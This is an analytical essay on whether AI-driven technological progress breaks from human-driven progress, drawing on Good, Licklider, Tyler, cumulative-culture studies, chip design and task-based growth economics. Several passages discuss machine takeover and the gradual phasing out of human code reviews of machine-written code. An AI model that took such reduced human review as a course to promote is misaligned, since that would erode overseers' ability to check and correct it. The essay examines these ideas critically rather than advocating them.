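# Man-machine symbiosis as a model of progress, and whether AI-driven development breaks with human-driven development

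## What is the claim that progress comes from a man-machine symbiosis?

Man-machine symbiosis is a system in which people and machines share the work and develop together. Researchers began writing about it around 1960, and the idea later became one side of an argument about what happens to technological progress once machines are better than people at producing it.

The joint-system view is that progress already comes from people, culture, machines and networks together, and that the machine part has long been growing and will keep growing without a single moment when everything changes. The phase view is that it is useful to distinguish a human-driven phase of development from a later machine-driven one, because growth may behave differently once people no longer limit it.

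The design of computer processors illustrates the disagreement. A modern processor has far too many parts for anyone to draw or check by hand, so nobody could design one without computers. Crediting only the engineers therefore leaves out software they depend on. But if the computers share the credit, then machines have been helping to design machines for decades, and an event that many people place in the future has, in some sense, already happened. A defender of the phase view can reply that the engineers decide what the chip is for and use software as a carpenter uses a saw. Both descriptions fit the facts about processors, but they lead to different expectations about what comes next.

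### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for expecting a break in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

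One possible objection is that the definition sets the bar too high for the argument to get started. Good had met a version of this objection from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be a waste of money, but he guessed that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost. He offered no calculation for this guess, yet his argument depends heavily on it, because it makes the step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it a short one.

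He was less sure whether the result would be good. He took another writer's estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, but added that the value could be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

Good compares the machine with any single person, but large teams design processors, using software and copying from decades of earlier designs. A machine could beat each member of the team at his or her own job and still be worse than the whole team with its tools. Good's conclusion may well survive this objection, since someone could run many copies of the machine and give them the same tools, but he did not include those steps in his argument.

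Good also saw a role for symbiosis, though a temporary one. Until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from men and machines in a very close relationship, which he would rather have called "biomechanical" than "symbiotic". In chess, for example, the computer brings speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the player brings imagination. He then qualified this by observing that much of what passes for imagination in an amateur is routine to a master, so a machine could acquire it too.

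### Tyler's reply: the explosion has already started

Tim Tyler, who publishes essays on evolution and machine intelligence on his own website, thinks Good was wrong about where the intelligence explosion starts. In the undated essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that the man-machine symbiosis is already such a system. In a spoken synopsis of the essay, he explains that by "explosion" he means exponential growth from a chain reaction. Here, better tools help people make better tools. By this definition, the explosion is millions of years old, and superintelligent machines will be a late part of it.

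After the processor, Tyler turns to programming as evidence that machines already help to design machines. When he started to program, he wrote everything in machine code and had 32K of memory, most of it taken up by the screen, so he spent much of his time fitting things in. Software has since taken over that work. Compilers turn readable programs into machine code, and other tools reorganise code, find errors and run tests. Tyler adds in *Against The Singularity* that computers now write most of the world's machine code.

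That last claim is true but a little imprecise. Compilers have produced nearly all machine code since they came into common use, but they make almost none of the decisions about what a program should do, because they translate what somebody has already specified. Any claim that machines do some percentage of the work therefore needs to include what was counted.

Tyler disagrees with people who say that nothing has started yet because human brains are not improving. He argues that even if individual brains are standing still, the machines were designed by networks of people with machines, and both the networks and the machines keep improving. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Tyler, 2013) adds that culture improves too. An engineer today has much the same DNA as one a century ago but a far better education. Tyler was writing in a dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky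 over what drives Moore's law, the long run of doublings in computing power. He rejected the idea of a period of human-caused development followed by an era of machine-caused development as a "hopelessly crude and impoverished model".

Tyler extends this claim from the present to the future by arguing that machines take over tasks one domain at a time. He doubts that "human-level" machine intelligence means much, since a machine that is roughly human-level overall will probably be vastly better than people at some things and vastly worse at others. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, he points out that machines had already passed people at chess and at factoring large numbers. There are too many separate tasks for machines to pass humans at all of them on the same day.

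Tyler thinks companies are the likely place for this to happen, because they improve themselves and already contain both people and machines. Human brains are the parts that are hard to upgrade, but he notes in another talk that a firm can replace them one at a time through ordinary automation. He calls the human brain a "convenient stepping stone". An organisation made only of machines would be at a disadvantage early on, because it could not use human labour while that labour was still worth having. Seeing companies as self-improving systems also makes it hard to time a take-off. Tyler asks whether, if Google turned out to be the company whose machines took off, the take-off would have started in 1996. That would have meant fifteen years of self-improvement by the time he wrote, with little sign of advanced machine intelligence.

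Tyler thinks progress will not suddenly speed up when the last people leave the process, though many writers expect it to because humans are slow. By then machines will be writing most of the code, so progress will already be rapid. People will still insist on checking the results in regular code reviews, which he describes as an enforced "controlled ascent". As they gain confidence, they will hold the reviews less often and so gradually drop out.

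Tyler gives no numbers for this, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a machine needs one hour to write a new version of a program and people need forty hours to review it. If they review every version, each one takes 41 hours. If they review one version in ten, the average falls to 5 hours. Reviewing one in a hundred brings it to 1.4 hours, and reviewing none brings it to 1. Tyler is right that ending the last reviews changes little, because by then they hardly slow the process. But going from reviewing every version to reviewing none still makes the process 41 times faster. Reducing reviews gradually spreads out that speed-up without shrinking it, and whether it takes thirty years or three months depends on how quickly people come to trust the machine.

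The argument from domains has a similar gap. Knowing that machines surpass humans in one domain at a time gives us the order of events but not the time between them. Good's argument only requires machines to surpass humans in one domain, the design of AI systems. Tyler could answer that AI design is itself a bundle of tasks, which machines will also take over one by one, and that seems plausible. But the dispute then depends on what happens within AI design, and the many other things machines can do are of limited help in settling it.

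Tyler also makes a concession in answering another sceptic, J. Storrs Hall. Hall had argued that a machine able to do computer science would only add one more scientist to a field already working hard on AI. Tyler replied that people could clone such a machine, which might have a greater effect than adding one human. This is a good reply, but it is awkward for Tyler's own position. Nobody can copy a trained engineer overnight. If it becomes possible to copy an equivalent machine, the supply of researchers could jump even though every earlier step was small.

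Tyler still expects "extremely rapid progress" and finds the prospect alarming. He says only that there will be no sudden break, because the existing, accelerating trend will continue. But the history he gives is less smooth. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years after the Cambrian explosion, and that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. The second rate is about ten million times faster. If both belong to one trend, it accelerated very sharply at some point, and someone who knew only the earlier part would have been badly surprised by the later part.

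### Licklider's symbiosis was meant to end

The best-known text on the subject, J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), is about half a century older than Tyler's dispute with Yudkowsky and uses the idea differently. It begins with the fig tree. Only one insect, a small wasp, pollinates the tree, and the wasp's larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig, so the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree to eat. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, wanted people and computers to depend on each other in roughly this way. He said that no such partnership existed in 1960.

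This separates Licklider from Tyler, for whom the symbiosis has existed for as long as people have used machines to make machines. Licklider would not have counted most of that. He borrowed the term "mechanically extended man" for the older arrangement, in which the operator supplies the initiative and direction and the machine only extends the operator's reach or sharpens his sight. He suggested the term "humanly extended machines" for large automated systems whose human operators mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. He denied that these were symbiotic either, and placed symbiosis between the two extremes.

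Tyler's story doesn't fit what Licklider meant by symbiosis, because one partner slowly becomes unnecessary. In its late stage, machines write the code and people occasionally review it, which looks a lot like Licklider's humanly extended machine. The biological comparison fits badly too, since a fig tree can't produce seeds without its wasps.

Licklider proposed a close partnership because the computer had to keep up with a person's thinking. Computers of the day solved problems that somebody had fully worked out beforehand. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle that way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to find an answer. By then the battle is over, and the answer only suggests a tactic that needs more simulation. Licklider wanted people to be able to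 think with a computer as they would with a colleague, and to get its help while they were still working out the question.

He had some evidence that this would help. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking for information, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had used the same definition of the speech-to-noise ratio. He spent several hours converting the figures to a common definition, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found that he had embarrassingly often chosen what to work on according to what was clerically feasible.

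Licklider was both the observer and the only subject of the study, and he stopped keeping full records when he noticed that keeping records was his main activity. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, and he didn't rely on it. If a computer did all of that 85 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, he would work between six and seven times as fast. To go any faster, he would need help with the remaining 15 per cent, which is when he did his thinking. The machine's share of the work, measured by working time, could thus reach 85 per cent while the person remained the only indispensable part.

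In Licklider's plan, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program had foreseen. Computers would do the routine work between decisions. He deliberately wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", because he thought man-computer symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technological systems. Machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of the things then considered uniquely human, and he was willing to concede to enthusiasts for artificial intelligence that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together.

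He also suggested how long the interim might last. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human history.

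The founding text on symbiosis divides history into phases, in which people first use simple tools, then work in close partnership with computers, and finally give way to machines working alone. Good's paper of a few years later has much the same order. Anyone who uses the word symbiosis to argue against dividing history into phases therefore disagrees with the man who made the word famous. The argument may still be right, but using the word isn't enough to support it.

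The Air Force estimate was decades too early. Andrej Karpathy (2023), looking back on the paper as an AI researcher in *Licklider 1960*, wrote in effect that Licklider had been right about how long computers would go on amplifying human intelligence. For more than sixty years, computers did the busywork while people did the thinking. At the end of 2023, Karpathy wrote that computers had begun to do some of the thinking only within about the last year. This long interim gives some support to the joint-system view, and it also falls within Licklider's range of "10 or 500" years.

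### Three claims and two kinds of break

Tyler's position is easier to judge in pieces, because it contains three claims that he tends to run together:

1. A joint system of people, culture, machines and networks makes technological progress.
2. Within that system the machine share rises gradually, and people matter less and less.
3. No discontinuity follows.

The processor is good evidence that a joint system makes progress, but it does not support any of the other claims on the list. I. J. Good accepted that people and machines would do the best work together for a while, and he still expected an intelligence explosion. Licklider built his whole programme on the partnership and kept people at the centre of it for as long as it lasted. A rise in the machines' share of the work, however it is measured, does not settle how much people matter, since Licklider's own working day suggests that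 a person can do a small part of the work and still set the pace for all of it. A gradual handover could end in an abrupt change in speed if the last part done by people was holding back the rest.

The claim that no discontinuity follows is also ambiguous. One kind of discontinuity is in rate, when progress speeds up or slows down relative to what the earlier trend predicted. Tyler quotes a clear example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the passage from a roughly human-level machine to full superintelligence might take "days rather than years", far faster than decades of steady improvement would suggest. Bostrom's later term "crossover", for the point after which a system mainly drives its own improvement, marks where such a change might begin. This is the kind of discontinuity that Tyler argues against, and code reviews and the slow progress through the domains bear directly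 on it.

A discontinuity in kind is a change in who does, directs or benefits from development, whatever its speed. Tyler's own *Measuring the Machine Takeover* (2009) gives an example. It proposed to measure the rise of machines by weighing them against living things, and found that nature was still far ahead. It then asked viewers when they would agree that a takeover had happened, suggesting the point at which machines made up 90 per cent of the mass of the biosphere, or civilisation was 99 per cent machine. Progress could follow its old trend line all the way there, and people would still have gone from running the process to being a small remnant of it.

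Tyler recognized this. In another talk from the same month, he predicted that a company with 99 per cent robots would probably be the most profitable kind, that competition would push every firm the same way, and that most humans would end up redundant in a society of mostly robots. He expected this to happen through ordinary business, without an uprising or a sudden leap in intelligence.

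## Is technological progress the work of a joint system of people, culture and machines?

Anthropologists have tested part of this claim on societies that had no computers and hardly any machines. They study cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Human brains have changed very little in the last ten thousand years, so better brains can't explain most of the progress from stone points to processors.

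Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, explain technological progress by treating a society as a "collective brain". Inventions come from many people copying, combining and slightly changing what others already do. This doesn't require a genius, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan got the credit. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same two authors and travelling among islands. Luck matters too, though it helps to have learned the right things beforehand. Charles Goodyear already knew about a rubber company's problems when he discovered how to toughen rubber after some of it touched a hot stove.

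It is easy to pick stories like these to fit a theory, and Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on examples because nobody has done the systematic analysis. They also offer a mechanism that researchers can test.

### How a population can lose a skill

The mechanism comes from Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most of them do worse than that person, because a learner sees only what the expert does and has to guess at the rest. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. Let α be how far the most common result falls short of the expert's, and β how widely the results spread. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is then

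Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having N chances to produce an unusually good learner. The constant 0.577 comes from the probability curve Henrich chose. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that β is 1, a typical copy of a fish hook falls 5 units short, and a typical copy of a fishing net falls 7 units short. The population then needs about 83 learners to keep making good hooks and about 616 to keep making good nets. If rising water divides 1,000 people into separate groups of 200, each group keeps its hooks but slowly loses its nets, although nobody has become less intelligent. Better teaching can make up for the missing people. If it reduced the shortfall for nets from 7 to 5, a group of 200 would be large enough to keep them.

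Muthukrishna and Henrich list writing, the printing press, television and the internet among the technologies that make copying more faithful, and most of these also give each learner more people to copy. They add that variety helps, since a society where everyone does the same thing has nothing to combine. They therefore think a society can have too much contact as well as too little, although they doubt that any real society has had too much.

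### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. At a site called Rocky Cape, there is one bone tool for every three stone ones from seven thousand years ago. By four thousand years ago there is one for every fifteen, and soon after that the bone tools disappear. Fish bones disappear from the island's record about 3,800 years ago. Henrich cites an estimate that fish had once supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. He also mentions a rival explanation, that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, and says that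 his argument does not depend on fishing.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, think the Tasmanian case fails. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have abandoned, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians of later centuries wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and passed on a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. In Henrich's model, the hardest skills should be lost first, but here an easy one was lost while harder ones survived. This is a serious problem for the theory's best-known example. Henrich can point to the other missing tools, but he concedes that the Tasmanians may never have developed some of them.

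Vaesen and colleagues also make a strong case against the model itself. The model assumes that learners can find the most skilled person and copy that person, but they cite fieldwork suggesting that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or copies whatever is most common, the link between population and skill disappears. The model also ignores other ways people might respond to declining skill. A group whose net-making gets worse, so that it catches 90 fish a day instead of 100, could practise more, trade, eat something else or accept the smaller catch.

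The best evidence for the theory from real societies is in Kline and Boyd (2010), *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*. Earlier tests had used groups living on continents, where neighbours swap ideas and nobody had recorded how often. Kline and Boyd studied ten island societies around the time of early European contact, and used ethnographic summaries to class each one's contact with other islands as high or low. They counted the tools people used to get food from the sea and scored each one's complexity. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. The number of tools ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people, and islands with small populations had simpler equipment. Ten societies is a small sample, though, and classing contact only as high or low is crude.

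Other tests have mostly gone against the theory. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and only two of them supported population size. Four of the other six supported environmental risk alone. On this explanation, people who could easily starve have more reason to make specialised tools, and *Tool use as adaptation* describes evidence for it among hunter-gatherers in North America. Among farmers and herders, however, Collard and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that larger populations had more tools with more parts, whatever the environmental risk. Mark Collard was also one of the theory's critics in 2016, so that result is unlikely to reflect a bias in the theory's favour.

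Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that most of the failed tests had counted the wrong population, because the theory concerns everyone who shares information and a census of one tribe leaves out the neighbours it learns from. They also denied that the fieldwork shows people learning only from their parents. On their reading, children learn first from their parents and then switch to someone better if they see one, as Aka foragers in Central Africa do when they learn from great hunters. They said other models reach similar results without Henrich's assumptions.

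The point about neighbours is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If we assume that any small population with many tools had helpful neighbours, and that any large one with few tools was badly connected, then no population count can refute the theory. To test it, researchers need to measure contact separately, as Kline and Boyd tried to do.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides who can see whose work. Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students for one such experiment in 2013, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students played a computer game in groups of two to sixteen, designing arrowheads and fishing nets, and the researchers reported that larger groups were better at keeping and improving their designs. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural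 complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Because the two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data, the experiment is weak support for either side.

Other experiments disagree as well. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found an advantage for larger groups among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. In an experiment that Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, the first generation of participants started out as experts, and skill then fell faster and further when each learner had fewer people to copy. This resembles what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. But Fay and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had people make paper planes after studying one, two or four earlier ones. Flight distance improved over the generations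 only among those who studied a single plane, and they improved about as much as people who practised alone. The extra planes may have been too much to remember.

*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) bears more directly on the joint-system view. Derex and Boyd had people and simple learning programs build virtual objects on a computer. Groups produced more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time, and the best results came from large groups that were only partly connected. The participants' own reasoning was still important in producing the innovations.

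The closest evidence for modern technology comes from cities. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research showing that a city twice the size of another produces more than twice as many patents. They take this as a sign that ideas combine more often where more people meet. But inventive people and the companies that employ them also move to big cities, and we can't separate the two explanations from the pattern alone.

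Henrich and his critics disagree about how much the number of people matters. Neither side thinks that isolated individuals invented the technology of any society. Vaesen and colleagues suggest specialisation as an alternative explanation, in which a blacksmith and a carpenter each master a difficult craft that the other never learns. A society of specialists depends on shared knowledge at least as much as one where everybody copies the best net-maker. The case for culture as a necessary part of progress therefore holds even if the link with population size is weak.

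### Machines that help to make machines

People used tools to make better tools long before computers. Around 1800 the English toolmaker Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut metal screws accurately. In such a lathe, a long screw moves the cutting tool along as the metal turns, so the screws it cuts are only about as accurate as its own. A toolmaker who makes a better screw can put it into the next lathe. The lathe can't start this improvement by itself because it copies the faults of its own screw into the new one, so somebody has to measure and correct them.

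Chip design has the same loop. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the switches that make up a processor. Intel's staff drew its layout by hand. The H100, a graphics processor that Nvidia announced in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors. A person drawing one every second without stopping would need more than 2,500 years to draw them all.

Engineers now write a description of what they want a chip to do, in a language that looks like ordinary programming. One program turns the description into logic circuits. Another lays out the circuits and the wires between them, and others simulate the result to find mistakes before a factory makes the chip. All this software runs on chips from earlier generations. When a faster chip comes out, engineers can run more simulations and try more layouts for the next one.

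The H100 generation of chips provides an example of one step in this loop. Nvidia's engineers used existing graphics processors to train a program to design smaller and faster versions of basic circuits, such as those that add two numbers. The program learned by trial and error. It made small changes to a circuit, ordinary design software calculated the size and speed of each new version, and the program received a higher reward for better circuits. Nvidia said that one adder the program designed took up 25 per cent less space than the standard software's version at the same speed, and that the new generation of chips contained nearly 13,000 instances of the program's circuits. AI companies then bought H100s in large numbers to train their own systems, including some that engineers use to write software.

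This example supports the joint-system view, but the figure of 13,000 makes the machines' share of the design look larger than it was. Adders are small, and all of these circuits together take up a small part of the chip. People chose which circuits to improve and decided to judge them by size and speed. The program took over work that older software had been doing and did it better, so the engineers' share of the job hardly changed.

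The lathe and the H100 both fit Tyler's picture of people and machines as a system that already improves itself. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he offers that system as an answer to the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who had asked for proof that an intelligent self-improving system could exist. But Drexler was asking about self-improving AI, and a system in which people correct the screw and set the reward doesn't prove that machines could improve themselves without people.

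### Tyler's two removal experiments

Tyler also proposed two thought experiments to show how much culture and machines contribute. Somebody had suggested testing whether people limit progress by checking whether laboratories run all night while researchers wait idle for results. Tyler objected that this test lumps culture in with the engineers. He proposed separating the two by looking at the demand for people without culture. The nearest real examples are feral children, who grew up with little or no human contact, and a shortage of them rarely holds companies back. His other experiment was to take Intel's tools away from its human employees. He thought the company's contribution to progress would stop immediately.

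Tyler is surely right that an engineer with no education or language could not design a processor, and that an educated engineer with no tools could not either. But removing the people would also stop progress. If Intel's employees had left and its tools had stayed, the company's contribution would have ended too, certainly when he was writing. A library full of engineering textbooks would achieve nothing without readers. By this method, people, culture and machines would each get full credit for Intel's progress, giving an impossible total of 300 per cent.

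Taking away a whole part of a system can't show how large that part's share is. Suppose that progress equals the number of people raised to the power 0.9, multiplied by the number of tools raised to the power 0.1. Without tools, progress is zero. It is also zero if the two powers are swapped, so Tyler's experiment has the same result in both cases. Yet doubling the tools would raise progress by about 7 per cent in the first case and about 87 per cent in the second.

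The example of feral children raises a separate problem. Companies don't look for untrained brains, but every trained engineer started out with one. A shortage of people could therefore limit the supply of engineers and hold up a company that would never hire a person without culture.

The collective-brain theory is also awkward support for Tyler's view that the improving parts of the system drive its progress. In Henrich's model, skill rises if enough people learn from one another, even though no brain improves. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, and a far larger proportion can read. Human brains can therefore contribute more to progress without improving, because there are more people, with better access to what others know.

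A more informative test would be to take away a tenth of Intel's computers, then give them back and take away a tenth of its engineers, and compare how much each loss slowed the next chip. Kline and Boyd did something similar when they compared island societies with larger and smaller populations instead of imagining one with no people. The same comparison can't be made for Intel because there is only one Intel. The answer would also depend on the date, since losing a tenth of the computers would have mattered much less in 1971, when the staff were drawing the layout by hand.

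## Do people matter less as machines do more of the work?

Tyler's second claim is that machines do a growing share of the work, so people matter less and less. The growing share is hard to dispute, but different ways of measuring how much people matter can lead to opposite conclusions.

A small hypothetical translation agency takes jobs that are all 100 pages long. Software translates 90 of the pages in a minute for a dollar. A human translator spends a day on the other ten, which are legal text, and earns 400 dollars. She does a tenth of the work by number of pages, but she gets more than 99 per cent of the money and takes up nearly all of the time. Adding a second translator would almost double the number of jobs the agency could finish, while adding a second copy of the software would make no difference. She therefore matters a little by page count, but a great deal by money, time and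 effect on output. If somebody then improves the software until it can handle legal text, her share falls to zero by all four measures.

### Do laboratories run all night?

In 2013, people argued about the time measure in the comments on Yudkowsky's *New report*, the post that announced his long paper on the intelligence explosion. One commenter proposed the all-night laboratory test, reasoning that if a laboratory only runs from nine to five, researchers who never had to eat or sleep could speed it up at least threefold.

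Other participants had worked in laboratories. One started each new version of a thesis program in the afternoon and saw the results the next morning. Another spent about three months designing and building an experiment, then almost a year collecting data around the clock. A third estimated that computers held up the work for about one week in an average month, and people held it up for the rest.

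Tyler thought the test was too crude. Computers finish their steps very quickly, partly because engineers built them to make up for human slowness, so they spend more time waiting for people than people spend waiting for them. He concluded that waiting time is almost useless for measuring how much each contributes.

He is right about contribution. A spreadsheet that does a month of arithmetic in a second is still useful even if it then sits unused until the accountant returns. But the test was meant to find out what limits the speed of research, which is more relevant to whether progress will jump when people leave the process.

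Another weakness of the test is that speeding up the researchers can change the result. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, lists the computing power for large experiments and the time they take to run among the possible bottlenecks. Faster researchers might spend more of the day waiting. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that a fast and clever reasoner would find something better to do than wait. Its example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and cost 3 billion dollars. The project finished two years early and 300 million dollars under budget, and the researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. It shows that people can remove a bottleneck, but it still took thirteen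 years.

### The last tenth of a job

Suppose a project takes people 1,000 hours, and each step starts only when the previous one has finished. Machines can do some of the steps 100 times faster.

| Share of the original work that machines do | Total time | Speed-up | People's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 hours | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 109 hours | 9.2 | 92% |
| 99% | 19.9 hours | 50 | 50% |
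| 99.9% | 11 hours | 91 | 9% |
| 100% | 10 hours | 100 | 0% |

When machines take over 90 per cent of a 1,000-hour project and finish their share in 9 hours, people still have 100 hours of work left. They do a tenth of what they used to do but account for 92 per cent of the time. Their delays also matter more, because a ten-hour illness that would have lengthened the original project by 1 per cent lengthens the automated one by 9 per cent.

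The gain from speeding up the people or the machines changes too. At 90 per cent, doubling the people's speed would cut the total from 109 hours to 59, while doubling the machines' speed would cut it only to 104.5. At 99 per cent, either change would cut the total to about 15 hours. Above that, speeding up the machines saves more time.

Tyler's claim therefore comes true in this example, but late. People's share of the time changes little as machines take over the first nine-tenths of the work, then falls almost to zero over the last tenth.

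The faster the machines are, the later this happens. If machines were 10,000 times faster than people, people's work would still take up 99 per cent of the time after they had handed over 99 per cent of it. Handing over the last 1 per cent would make the whole project about another 100 times faster. A steady rise in the machines' share of the tasks can therefore end in a very large speedup, though a slow handover would spread it out over time, as with Tyler's code reviews.

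Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. Another participant in the 2013 discussion used it to explain why chips had not improved at an ever-increasing rate even though computers did much of the design work. As long as people do some fixed fraction of the work, they eventually limit its pace. The participant added that other limits would remain even without people, since Intel would still have to build a factory before making the new chips.

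### Weak links

Most of the economy is more flexible than a single line of steps, because a firm that is short of one thing can often use more of another. Economists study this with a task model of automation, which Joseph Zeira introduced in 1998 and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. For example, a clerk who earns 30 dollars an hour and processes ten invoices an hour costs the firm 3 dollars per invoice. A machine that costs 60 dollars an hour will replace the clerk once it can process more than twenty invoices an hour. Automation in this model means that tasks move from people to machines as machines improve or wages rise.

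How the remaining workers fare depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch towards an input when its relative price falls. If the elasticity is above one, firms buy so much more of the cheaper input that they spend more on it in total. If it is below one, they buy only a little more and spend less on it. If tyres become almost free, a carmaker still needs an engine for every car, so engines take up a larger share of its budget.

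Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the tasks in an economy complement each other, as tyres and engines do, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. If the tasks that machines do become half as expensive relative to those that people do, firms use only about 23 per cent more of them relative to people's tasks, so relative spending on them falls by almost 40 per cent. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks "weak links" because every one is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output.

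They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some of the tasks and everything else stayed the same. Let s be the share of total spending that now goes to those tasks, and σ the elasticity. Output would then grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with infinitely fast machines. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so even infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent, or by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Making machines infinitely productive at all of it would raise output by 18 per cent.

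That is a surprisingly small number, and it depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, the same change would multiply output by more than three, and if σ were 1, output would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti support their choice with a review of many studies that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3. Other estimates they cite range from 0.4 to 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the one between capital and labour. This is reasonable evidence about the economy so far, but weaker evidence about one in which firms can redesign their work around very cheap machine labour. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints on growth.

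Computing power can be the scarce part instead of people. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a similar formula for AI research, with an elasticity of about 0.83 between researchers and computing power. In that formula, even if an unlimited supply of automated researchers replaced people entirely, a fixed stock of computing power would limit the speedup in AI software progress to about 30 times.

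### Labour's share of income since 1950

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in 2019. By Jones and Tonetti's account, they stressed that bottlenecks may limit how much automation raises growth, though growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Until then, the tasks that are hardest to automate can keep a large share of income, because they become expensive as everything else gets cheaper.

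The American figures so far fit this well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Over the same years, labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent, and it was 67 per cent as late as 2000.

Labour's share stayed fairly steady because two large effects nearly cancelled out. When firms give another task to machines, some income moves from workers to the owners of capital. But when machines get better at the tasks they already do, those tasks become cheaper and absorb less of total spending. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, and at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared. This is good evidence that machines mattered a great deal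 to growth, even though labour's share moved little.

Computers show how misleading an income share can be. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3 per cent because their prices fell faster than people found new uses for them. In the 2013 discussion, Tyler suggested comparing people and machines by cost or by weight. By cost, computers have become less important since 2000, which is surely not what he wanted to show.

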